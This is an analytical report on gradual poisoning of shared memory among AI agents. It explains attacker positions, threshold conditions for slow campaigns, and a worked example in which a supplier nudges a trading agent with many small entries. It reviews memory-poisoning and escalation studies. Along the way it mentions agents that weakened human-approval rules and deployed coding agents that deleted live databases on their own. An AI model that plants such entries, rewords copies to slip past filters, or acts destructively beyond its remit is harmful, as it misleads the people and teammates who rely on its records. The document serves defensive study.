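# Gradual Poisoning of Shared Context Between AI Agents

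## Agents, shared context and who can write to it

Gradual poisoning of shared context manipulates AI agents by adding many small, plausible entries to the text and data that several agents read. Each entry is too minor or too ordinary to stand out, but together they change what the agents conclude or do. Gradual poisoning is related to two older topics in language model security: prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, and training-data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Most published experiments plant a single bad entry and measure its lasting effect. Few follow a slow campaign, so published success rates usually measure the effect of one entry rather than the combined effect of many added over time.

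An agent here is a language model run in a loop. It reads inputs, calls tools such as a web search or a trading interface, takes actions, and reads the results before its next step. Everything the model is given at a step sits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the steps so far, the results of tool calls and any notes the software has fetched from storage. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that nothing in the sequence structurally separates instructions from data, and that a model cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from.

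An agent that works for weeks will accumulate more context than its window can hold. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for memory systems, which condense earlier context and carry facts, preferences and past experience into later sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) observes that a larger window improves recall within one session, but its contents do not pass to future sessions unless something saves them. Dash and colleagues sort what agents save into three types: facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures, which are reusable steps that the agent loads and follows. Procedures are the most valuable target because they direct what the agent does instead of only informing it.

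The running example is an imaginary investment firm with three agents. The data agent gathers company filings, news and prices and writes short notes on them. The analyst agent reads the notes and writes a view of each company. The trading agent reads those views and places orders. All three save their work in one research log and search it before each task. The analyst and trading agents are downstream agents because their decisions depend on what others have written. The trading agent never opens the article behind a note, so it has only the note and the view that the analyst agent based on it.

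### Four kinds of shared context

Shared context is any text or data that more than one agent reads before acting. Early teams of agents mostly kept private memories and sent each other messages, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). Later designs gave the whole team a common database, blackboard or set of documents. This reduced duplicated work, but it also led to clutter and competing writes, and the designs lacked role-based access control.

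The research log is a memory store, the part of shared context that agents save and search again in later tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's retrieved context as the combined results of two searches with the same query, one of the agent's private store and one of the common store. An agent can therefore retrieve a finding that another agent wrote to the common store without the two exchanging messages. In the simplest version, the search selects entries only by how close their meaning is to the query.

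*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter design, in which each write records the writing agent, the content, the scope within which others may see it, its place in time, and its provenance (who or what produced it, and from which earlier entries). Some of the researchers are at the vendor Caura.ai. An entry's scope can be a single agent, a defined team, the whole organisation, or a restricted group defined by a policy. Search results depend on the query, who is asking, and whether a later entry has replaced an earlier one. If the provenance field is missing, an auditor can see that a fact is in the store but not how it got there.

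A message board holds posts that agents read during a task, often instead of direct messages. In the system described in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through the board, have no separate memory, and decide for themselves what to post. One agent looks for contradictions among the posts, and another clears the board to save space. Boards can also carry labels. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes blocks of shared memory that typically record who added them, when, and what type of data they contain.

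A document store is a collection of files, such as reports, policies or manuals, that agents look up when a task needs them. People often write most of its contents. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace in which owners control everything, stewards can edit the contents and task specifications, and viewers can load and query the workspace without changing the base copy.

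A data feed is a stream of items, such as prices or headlines, from a supplier. The agents read it, but nobody on the team writes to it. If all three of the firm's agents subscribe to the same price feed, a wrong value can reach each of them without appearing in the research log.

Besides controlling who can write, a system needs a rule for entries that disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several: the last write wins, the store keeps every version, a set number of agents must agree, the software averages the claims weighted by each agent's confidence, or one agent owns each region of the store. These rules would give a patient attacker different openings. If the last write wins, whoever writes most often tends to set the current value. A vote protects the store only if the voters did not all read the same source. Margalit and colleagues found that in MemClaw, the working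 service they measured, a filter against near-duplicates could reject a contradicting entry before the system checked it for contradictions. A correction usually resembles the statement it corrects, so such a filter could protect whichever version arrived first.

### Write, store, retrieve, use

Yang and colleagues reduce the working of a memory to two operations. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one task in each, and let $M_t$ be the state of the memory after session $t$. Before a session begins, the system searches the memory that the previous session left behind:

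$c_t = r(M_{t-1}, task_t)$

Here $c_t$ is the retrieved text, and $r$ stands for any search method, from a simple ranking by similarity to a walk through a graph of linked notes. The software places $c_t$ in the context window together with the request. The agent then works, and its trajectory is the full record of the session: the request, every action, every result that came back, and the final answer. When the session ends, the system updates the memory:

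$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, trajectory_t)$

The update $U$ can extract facts, or merge, link or rewrite entries. Its form varies between products, and Yang and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about it.

The two lines form a loop. The trajectory depends on $c_t$, which came out of $M_{t-1}$, and then goes into $M_t$. An old entry can therefore shape an answer and re-enter the memory as part of that answer, in new words and with a new date. Yang and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from what their benchmark writes back, to avoid simply copying old memories. The benchmark still writes back the agent's actions and conclusions, which may be based on the old entry. In a shared log, the loop also runs through several agents, because the data agent's trajectory updates $M$ and the analyst agent's next search reads it.

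Writing happens through four channels, in the account that Dash and colleagues give:

- An explicit instruction to save something, which the agent carries out as given.
- A standing policy in the system prompt, for example to keep whatever seems relevant. The model judges each incoming item against it.
- Compaction, in which the system summarises a long history when the window fills up or the session ends. The model picks what looks important, typically with no requirement to separate trusted from untrusted sources.
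- The turning of a completed task into a reusable procedure, when the agent judges that its own steps are worth repeating.

Only the first channel needs text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model infers what to keep, so a false but ordinary-looking statement can enter the log without any instruction for a filter to catch. These three channels are therefore best suited to gradual poisoning. However, Dash and colleagues' benchmark tests individual planted payloads, not campaigns.

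Storage also changes entries. Lin and colleagues include indexing, compression, merging and eviction in this phase, and note that a lesson distilled from a poisoned entry may rank higher in later searches than the entry itself. Retrieval can be automatic or on request, and Dash and colleagues tested two agent systems, one of each kind. Hermes loads a snapshot of its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a bad entry is present for every task, related or not. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, so a bad entry has to match a query before it is retrieved.

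### Who can write what

An attacker's position determines which of these routes they can use. Most published cases involve one of four positions, each of which has a counterpart at the imaginary firm.

| Position | Can write | Cannot write |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Own pages, and posts or files in any open place that the agents read | The research log itself; system prompts; other people's pages |
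| Data supplier | Every value or record in its own feed | Other suppliers' feeds; the agents' notes about the data |
| Ordinary user | Requests and attachments in own sessions, and through them whatever the agent saves | Other users' entries, if the store enforces ownership |
| Member of the agent team | Log entries and messages under its own identity | Other agents' prompts, and entries outside its scope, if the store enforces scope |

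An attacker who can only publish a web page has the weakest position, though also the easiest to obtain. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot see or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user, and does not know which model is running. For the attack to work, the agent must save something, what it saves must carry the attacker's meaning, and a later task must retrieve it. At the firm, the attacker's words reach the log only in the form of the data agent's note about them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) considers an outsider with more access, who can post in the Slack or Discord channels where the agents work and place text in documents they may read, but who cannot access their files, source code or model weights.

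A data supplier is better placed to poison shared context than the experiments suggest. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker controls part of a single tool result, and every later result is clean. This design is sensible for measuring how long a single planted entry lasts, and it tests what this report calls a delayed plant, meaning one entry stored now that takes effect in a later task. A real supplier that turned hostile would also control the values it supplied later, which is the access a slow campaign needs.

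Ordinary users write to memory by using the system. Lin and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack that used only queries to make an agent write and save a malicious record. How far the record spreads depends on the store. Dash and colleagues exclude stores with several users from their study, so their results do not directly cover a research log that the whole firm shares.

The fourth position is inside the team. *PropGuard* (2026) models a team as a graph whose arrows show which agent can send messages to which. It assumes that the attacker has compromised some agents through their system prompts, memory entries or tool outputs, and aims to influence the rest through them. The attacker doesn't need to persuade another agent to save anything, because the compromised agent's entries go straight into the log under a legitimate name. Other agents may then forward, summarise or store its messages,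 as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes. Direct write access to a store can be very powerful even when the attacker adds few entries. In AgentPoison, another attack that Lin and colleagues review, planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the store and the attack succeeded in over 80% of cases. Those entries were optimised to respond to a trigger, so the success rate applies to backdoors and not to a gradual shift.

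One position can also lead to another. If a web author gets one false note past the data agent, the note appears to the trading agent to come from another agent.

### How this differs from poisoning training data

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input, but poisoned context does not. The same model behaves as it did before once its log is clean, so in principle, removing the false entries and everything derived from them is enough to end their influence on future tasks. Removing them does not undo orders that the trading agent has already placed.

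Most of the difficulty lies in removing everything derived from the poisoned records. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted poisoned records that agents then converted into reusable skills, which the software stored separately. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through those skills persisted, even though the underlying model was unchanged. The study again concerns delayed plants, and it measured whether the system selected a skill that automated checks flagged as harmful, not whether real damage followed.

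Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, tested the removal of harmful skills in a setting with no attacker. Their agent wrote skills from its own completed tasks, and some of the skills were faulty. Its success rate on 50 command-line tasks peaked at 62.3% in the third round and fell to 50.0% by the fifth. Deleting the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting the skills derived from them as well recovered 6.7 points in total, leaving 5.6 unrecovered.

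Shang and colleagues call the contamination irreversible, which seems too strong. The model's weights were fixed and only its pool of skills changed, so restoring the third-round pool should restore the third-round agent, apart from noise. Deleting contaminated skills is not equivalent, because it leaves other skills from later rounds that may conflict with one another and does not supply the better skills the agent might have written from a clean pool. The results are also imprecise, with confidence bands about 30 points wide. Cleanup is still a practical problem, however, because the fuller version required a complete record of which skills were derived from which, and existing skill libraries do not keep one.

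Even with such a record, thorough removal can erase a large share of the derived memories. Lin and colleagues describe a test of LinEra, a system that treats every source visible to the writer as a parent of the new entry. When the writer summarised whole sessions, removing 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the loss was 3.8%.

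The weights stay the same unless developers train models on what their agents have stored or done, as some do. *FailForge* (2026) describes a method that guides a teacher model with a written skill, removes the skill's text from the resulting runs, and trains a student model on those runs, so that the procedure ends up in the student's weights. *MDSKILL* (2026) also trains stored skills into the model. Neither work studies poisoning, but if the firm trained a model on its agents' past runs like this, cleaning the research log afterwards would not remove what the model had already learned. The firm would then need machine unlearning, which removes the influence of selected data from a trained model. *OBLIVION* (2026) distinguishes this from clearing a revoked skill out of an agent's files, memory entries and task records.

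## How gradual poisoning differs from a single injection

Gradual poisoning depends on two thresholds. The first is how suspicious a new entry must look before a filter, a human reviewer or the agent's own judgment rejects it. The second is how far the context must lean in one direction before the downstream agent that reads it changes its behaviour. A gradual attacker adds entries that each stay below the first threshold until together they pass the second.

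In symbols, let $s(e)$ be how suspicious an entry $e$ looks to the check, and let $\tau$ be the level at which the check flags it. Let $b(M)$ be how strongly a memory $M$ pushes the agent towards the attacker's outcome, and let $\theta$ be the level at which the agent's decision changes. Starting from an honest memory $M_0$, an attacker poisons it gradually by deliberately adding entries $e_1, \dots, e_n$ such that:

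- $s(e_i) < \tau$ for every entry, so the check passes each one;
- $b(M_0 \cup \{e_i\}) < \theta$ for every entry, so none of them is enough by itself;
- $b(M_0 \cup \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}) \geq \theta$, so together they change the decision.

The middle condition is easy to overlook. If one entry could change the decision by itself, the attack would be a single well-disguised injection, no matter how many other entries surrounded it.

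Suppose the imaginary firm's trading agent buys a company's shares when the analyst agent scores the company at 70 or more out of 100. One company has a score of 50. A news supplier with an interest in the share price could report a takeover, which might add 20 points at once, but the data agent could check this against company filings. The supplier could instead publish ten mildly flattering items, about a renewed contract or a well-regarded new manager, each worth two points. No single item would justify a closer look, and the tenth would bring the score to 70 and trigger the purchase.

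In a real model, the items' effects may not simply add up. The tenth item may count for less than the first, or several items may count for more together because they seem to confirm one another. Search also matters, because if the analyst agent retrieves only five entries per task, ten items cannot all directly affect one decision. The rest could only affect it through something that carries over between tasks, such as a running assessment of the company that the agent rewrites each time.

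### One entry or many

A single injection and a delayed plant both break the middle condition, because one entry is enough to produce the effect.

| | Single injection | Delayed plant | Gradual poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of writes | One | One that works, perhaps after several tries | Many |
| Content | Usually an instruction | Often an instruction to save something; the saved entry can be a plain statement | Mostly plain statements |
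| Time to effect | As soon as the agent reads it | In a later task that retrieves the entry | After enough entries have built up |
| Persistence | Ends with the session, unless the agent saves it | Lasts until someone removes the entry and whatever derives from it | Lasts until someone removes enough of the entries and whatever derives from them |
| Reversal | Discard the input and restart the task | Find one entry and its descendants | Find many entries; removing one may change nothing |
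| What a filter can check | The whole attack in one input | The whole attack when the agent reads or saves it | A small part of the attack at a time |

Gradual poisoning depends on several entries that work only in combination, so the number of writes alone is a poor way to tell it from a single injection. An attacker might try to plant the same entry 20 times before the agent saves it, and the attack would still rely on that one entry.

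Extra items can also make the poisoning harder to find during a clean-up. If the supplier publishes twelve items instead of ten, they add 24 points when 20 would be enough, so deleting any one of them still leaves the company's score above 70. An investigator who reran the decision without each item in turn would see no change and might clear all twelve.

Gradual poisoning also has drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker needs continued access to the shared context, and every extra write is another chance for someone to notice. Honest entries may offset the false ones, and the store may merge or evict early items before later ones arrive. An attacker therefore has reason to use this method mainly when a single strong entry would fail, but the experiments on delayed plants suggest that a single entry often succeeds.

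### Experiments with delayed plants

Lin and colleagues review MINJA, an attack that uses only queries. The attacker asks the kind of question a victim might ask and adds text that leads the agent to reason towards a harmful conclusion. The agent saves the exchange as a record of past work. Over successive queries, the attacker shortens the added text so that the agent will readily retrieve the resulting record when a victim asks a real question. The agent then follows the record as an example.

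MINJA belongs with the delayed plants because each malicious record it creates can mislead the agent on its own once retrieved. It looks gradual from the attacker's side because creating those records takes a series of queries. MINJA dates from early 2025, so it targeted older models than the other experiments in this section. Later tests found it less effective under more realistic conditions.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker is an outsider who controls only a document, such as a web page or an email, that a user gives to an assistant. Text in the document induces the assistant to save false information about the user. The assistant may retrieve that information and act on it in a later conversation, when the document is no longer present.

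The researchers paired documents with false memories in 700 combinations. In 500 of these, the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it was about actions an agent should take. They tested six models from 2026. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, saved 64.2%. For memories about actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. Every model's rate fell when a separate program decided what to save.

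A saved false memory affects later sessions only if the system retrieves and uses it. To test this, the researchers took 400 of the false memories, placed each among harmless ones, and started a new session. The system retrieved the false memory in 90% to 98% of cases when the user's new request was on a related topic, and in 3% to 18% when it was not. Once retrieved for a related request, the memory shaped the conversation in 42% to 85% of cases and an agent's actions in 60% to 89%. The paper's introduction describes the 60% to 89% range as a retrieval rate, but its abstract and results table give it as the rate of use after retrieval.

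The overall success rate is the product of the three stages. For GPT-5.4, in conversations on a related topic, it was:

$94.0\% \times 95.7\% \times 45.6\% \approx 41.0\%$

That was the lowest rate among the five models with full results in this setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 73.9%. For agent actions, the overall rate ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%. On unrelated topics, the rate never exceeded 5.0% in either group. A planted memory therefore has most of its effect when a later task concerns its subject. A campaign could spread entries over more subjects, though Pulipaka and colleagues did not test such a campaign.

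In one of their smaller experiments, they phrased the attack text in 20 ways and tried each on 30 cases with three models. Versions that openly asked the assistant to save the fact succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 95.8% on Kimi K2.6 and 24.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Versions that only hinted that the assistant should remember it succeeded 8.3%, 3.3% and 0% of the time, respectively. A gradual attacker wants entries that contain no instruction, but the assistants mostly failed to save such entries in this experiment.

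This result may not apply to the firm's research log. An assistant has little reason to save a remark about its user that appears at the end of an unrelated document, but the data agent's job is to record what it reads about companies.

A detector can also look for an open request. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, the numbers a model computes while it reads. The best classifiers separated poisoned documents from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the poisoned documents contained text designed to trigger a save, so these results give little reason to expect the classifiers to catch a slanted note without such text.

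The researchers also estimated how often the attack would succeed if the attacker could try several texts and needed only one to work. The highest overall success rate rose from 73.9% to 74.0% for conversations and from 66.0% to 70.0% for actions. Each attempt tried to plant the same memory, so these gains do not measure the effect of accumulated poisoning. The main experiments used one poisoned document per session. The researchers did not test repeated exposure, which they say might make the attack stronger or longer-lasting.

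### Drift without an attacker

An agent's stored state can also shift when nobody is attacking it. A user might tell an agent to skip confirmation for one small job, and the agent might record this as a standing preference. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark called ULSPB to study such cases. It has 350 settings, starting with 70 routine chats in English and Chinese, each with 24 turns and no attack. The rest are four variants of each chat, each with one item injected at a random point, such as a false tool message or a note from a web page.

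The researchers ran each setting three times on four models in OpenClaw, resetting the stored state after each chat. They then scored the changes to the files that shape the agent's later behaviour:

$HS = \sum_f W_f \cdot \frac{A_f + T_f + U_f}{3}$

Each changed file $f$ gets three scores from 0 to 3 for how far the new text weakens permission checks ($A$), widens the use of tools ($T$) and lets the agent act unchecked ($U$). The weight $W$ is 3 for long-term memory, core instructions and tool defaults, 2 for files on the agent's identity and the user's profile, and 1 for short-term notes. An edit to long-term memory with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would add 6 points.

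| Model | Average score, routine chat | Average score with one injection, lowest to highest of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 to 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 to 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 to 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 to 4.96 |

On every model, at least one type of injected version scored lower than the routine chat alone, even though the injected versions contain the entire routine chat plus one hostile item. Most of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 0.55 to 0.94. The injections therefore added little that the benchmark could reliably measure, and the routine chats seem to account for most of the score.

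This is good evidence that stored state can become riskier without an attack, but weaker evidence that it does so gradually. The score compares the files before and after a chat, so one bad edit at turn 20 could score the same as a series of small ones. The chats are also not a random sample of ordinary use, because GPT-5.4 wrote them around patterns such as the erosion of confirmation, which is close to the harm the score measures. When Xu and colleagues built 50 chats from public logs of real conversations, the scores were lower, though still above zero on every model.

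The score tends to overstate the risk. Seven people judged 40 of the changes, and the score flagged 86.7% of those a majority considered risky, but also many that they rated as minor. It rates stored text, so a high score does not show that an agent would later do something harmful.

This kind of drift differs from gradual poisoning in intent, which a memory store does not normally record. An attacker who copied a careless user's habits could leave the same entries. StateGuard, a defence from the same paper, avoids the problem by checking each change to the stored state, whoever caused it.

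### Does a slow build-up raise the failure rate?

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested agents with requests that become riskier over a conversation. Each agent worked on a folder of office files while a simulated employee sent it requests. In one example, the employee first asks for a summary of the files and an explanation of the rules for releasing software. The employee then asks for a harmless edit that raises a test requirement from 80% to 90%, mentions a deadline, and finally asks the agent to weaken the rule that a human must approve each release. The attack counts as successful only if the file ends up in an unsafe state that the researchers defined in advance.

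The benchmark has 157 such chains, of which 22 contain only harmless requests. Across nine models, the attack succeeded in 623 of 1,403 scored cases, or 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, 92.9%. In chains about loss of control, where the agent weakens human oversight of an AI system, the rate across all models was 93.3%. The paper's policy discussion gives slightly different rates, 42.6% overall and 94.0% for loss of control, but the counts for the individual models yield 44.4% overall.

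Bisconti and colleagues also grouped the chains by when the risky request arrived. Attacks succeeded less often when the request came in the first turn than when it followed some harmless work, and most often when it came between turns 3 and 10. The researchers take this as support for the idea behind the benchmark's name, that an agent comes to accept in small steps what it would otherwise refuse.

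The comparison cannot show that a request's position in the chain caused the difference in success rates, because the early and late groups consist of different chains. A request in turn 1 and a request in turn 8 concern different files and risks. Success rates ranged from 31.5% to 93.3% between categories of chain, so a different mix of categories could account for the whole difference. Each model also ran each chain only once, so the random variation between runs of the same chain is unknown.

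The results for individual models are also mixed. GPT-5.3 Codex failed on 72% of the chains labelled "slow-boil", compared with 23.1% overall. Devstral 2512 showed nearly the opposite pattern, failing on every chain in which the risk came early or escalated fast, compared with 50.6% overall.

The harmless chains set ordinary requests in sensitive workplaces. The agents refused only five of 1,020, so the lower attack rates do not come from agents that refuse everything. An agent can still have a low attack rate because it does little work. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in another agent framework, its attack rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the share of harmless tasks in which it changed a file also fell, from 91.9% to 6.4%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a slow build-up. To do that, the researchers would need to send the same risky request in three separate conversations,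 once in the first turn, once after eight turns that lead up to it, and once after eight turns of unrelated work. The third conversation would separate the effect of gradual steps from the effect of a longer conversation.

Even a clear effect would be about escalation by a user, not poisoned context. The risky request comes from the person the agent is supposed to serve, and no third party writes to anything that several agents read. The final request is also visible in full, so a check of each request separately could catch it, whereas gradual poisoning has no single entry that such a check could catch.

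### Cases in deployed products

Laboratory rates for planted memories may not apply to real products, because the software around a model strongly affects them. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with a setup modelled on ChatGPT's, it saved 97% of the false memories in a test of 100. The same model saved 3% with a setup modelled on Claude's and 1% with one modelled on Gemini's. These two setups changed the system prompt, the memory tool and the way the software presented documents.

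The researchers tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of four assistants, using 25 for each assistant that had already worked in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories even though its memory feature was on, and sometimes reported a saved memory that the researchers could not find. Because the attacks were preselected, these figures measure how well the laboratory copied the products, not how often a new attack would succeed. The test also stopped once the assistant had saved the memory, so it did not cover later use of the memory.

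Security companies have reported related problems outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, and a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team. They describe both as evidence that malicious web pages and planted recommendations can corrupt an assistant's memory in realistic settings. In its report's title, Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning" and says it is done for profit. For example, a company might try to make an assistant remember that the user prefers the company's brand.

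Both are cases of planting. A saved preference for one brand can affect a later recommendation on its own, so it does not meet the definition of gradual poisoning. Recommendation poisoning could still have a cumulative effect if many companies did it. An assistant's memory might fill with plausible preferences invented by different companies, until its advice had little to do with what the user wanted. No single attacker would have planned this result, and removing one company's entry would not fix the advice.

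Bisconti and colleagues mention two other well-known failures of deployed agents. A Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, and a Cursor agent deleted a company's database and its backups. As far as the public accounts show, both agents did this on their own, without an outsider poisoning their context with false entries.

None of these cases is a slow campaign. One likely reason is that a single planted memory often works, so attackers do not need a slow campaign yet. Another is that a series of small, plausible entries would be harder to recognise and report, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

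## How repeated content and framing change a model's judgments

A model's weights stay fixed while an agent works, but the model's answers can still change. The model computes how likely each possible next word is from all the text in its context window, so any added entry can shift those probabilities. The added text can serve as evidence. If ten notes praise a company, a favourable view of it becomes more likely. The model can also continue a pattern in the text, so after a long run of reviews that ended in "no", another "no" may become more likely, even when the earlier reviews concerned other items.

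The two effects should respond differently to copies. A copy adds no information, so sound reasoning from evidence gives it no extra weight. But a copy extends a pattern as well as an original does. Researchers often describe either effect as a change in a model's "belief", meaning the probability it assigns to a claim or the answer it gives.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a model starts with a 10% belief in a false claim, and each repetition multiplies the odds by 1.2. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If the model counts every repetition as independent, the odds $O_n$ and the belief $p_n$ after $n$ repetitions are:

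$O_n = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.2^n, \qquad p_n = \frac{O_n}{1 + O_n}$

Twelve repetitions bring the belief to 49.8%, and the thirteenth takes it to 54.3%. If the model instead identifies all 13 as coming from one source and counts them once, the odds are 1.2 to 9 and the belief stays near 12%. These figures are illustrative, because the factor of 1.2 is arbitrary and none of the experiments below estimated it.

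Many real reports fall between these extremes. Two journalists might interview the same manager but check different records. For reports whose errors follow a normal distribution and share a correlation $\rho$, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard result: $k$ reports are worth $k / [1 + (k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 13 reports are worth 2.8, which would bring the belief in the example to about 16%. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3 and would leave the belief near 17%. Sound reasoning about related reports therefore produces a ceiling of its own. (Averaging doesn't solve the problem for numerical reports either, since an error they all share does not cancel out.)

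### Do models count copies as separate evidence?

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a medium-sized effect, and other work that found the effect even for statements people knew to be false. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes an early experiment that found a similar effect in a language model, but its authors doubt that the result holds for newer models.

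Shao and colleagues tested whether current models can discount related reports when told how the reports are related. Each model received six reports about a yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct answer exactly. They could also express the weight a model gave to three agreeing reports from one source as an equivalent number of independent reports.

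At a dependence of 0.3, the correct weight for the three reports together is 1.70. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both came within 0.01 of it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 2.64. When the second and third reports added nothing, so that the correct weight was 1, Haiku gave the three reports a weight of 2.91, counting one source almost three times. The two accurate models reasoned before answering and Haiku did not, so the gap may reflect that setting more than the models themselves. The prompt also supplied information that an attacker would hide.

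*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested what happens without it. Four older models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. The prompt contained one to ten news reports with identical text, each from a different invented outlet. In other versions, the reports had different wording or came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

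| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 reworded reports | 3 copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The two small models accepted far more claims after three copies of a report than after one, and the note made no significant difference to them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from one copy to three was not significant, and the note reduced acceptance to zero. The small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, but this drop is hard to interpret. With five or ten reports, phi4 sometimes ran out of space before reaching a verdict, which counted as not accepting the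 claim and may explain part of its drop.

Apparent variety among the reports also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three reworded reports. A note that these were rewrites of one story lowered its acceptance rate only to 36%, although a similar note had worked completely on identical copies. Attackers already have reason to reword copies to get past duplicate filters, and rewording could also make the copies more convincing.

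Existing knowledge gave some protection. When the claims contradicted facts that Metales and colleagues expected models to know, phi4 accepted 7% of them with no report and 24% after three copies of one. News about a small company is more like the claims about invented people, because the model may have nothing to compare it with. Plausibility probably matters too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted an outside error more often when they already gave that answer some probability.

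Both experiments put all the reports in one prompt, so the results measure the effect of volume and do not cover a campaign in which an agent reads the copies weeks apart.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of longer exposure in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked the question again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Both tasks used 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas.

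In the reading and research tasks, no one tried to persuade the model. It either read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure or searched for material itself, and then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also measured its behaviour by giving it a job in which its choice of tool or action implied a position. Each cell in the table shows how often the stated answer changed, then how often the behaviour changed.

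| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% / 40.6% | 72.7% / 43.3% | 13.5% / 10.1% | 1.7% / 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% / 40.0% | 27.2% / 37.8% | 18.4% / 17.8% | 10.6% / 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 17.8% | 24.4% / 19.4% | 6.7% / 15.6% | 5.3% / 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% / 23.9% | 37.8% / 25.0% | 12.2% / 9.1% | 10.1% / 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% / 25.6% | 9.5% / 23.6% |
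| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% / 23.3% | 10.8% / 24.7% |

The persuasion figures are for arguments that supplied relevant facts, one of five techniques the researchers tried. Reading and research are closer to shared context than the other two, since an agent searching a research log usually isn't arguing with anyone. Research changed stated answers less than reading did, possibly because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts. The data agent at the imaginary firm also writes short notes, so its colleagues' stated answers might shift less too.

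After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated answers but 9.9% of its actions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% of its answers and 23.6% of its actions. If the firm checked its trading agent by asking what it thinks of a company, it could miss a change in how the agent trades.

These figures probably include changes that the content did not cause. The protocol compares answers before and after a task, but it has no control condition in which the model reads the same amount of neutral text. Some answers would change anyway if the question were repeated, and any earlier text can affect them.

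### A run of one-sided verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for accumulated message effects on LLM judgments, tested that last possibility. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. In the one-sided histories, 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same. These verdicts were accurate and concerned other items, so they offered no evidence about the new one.

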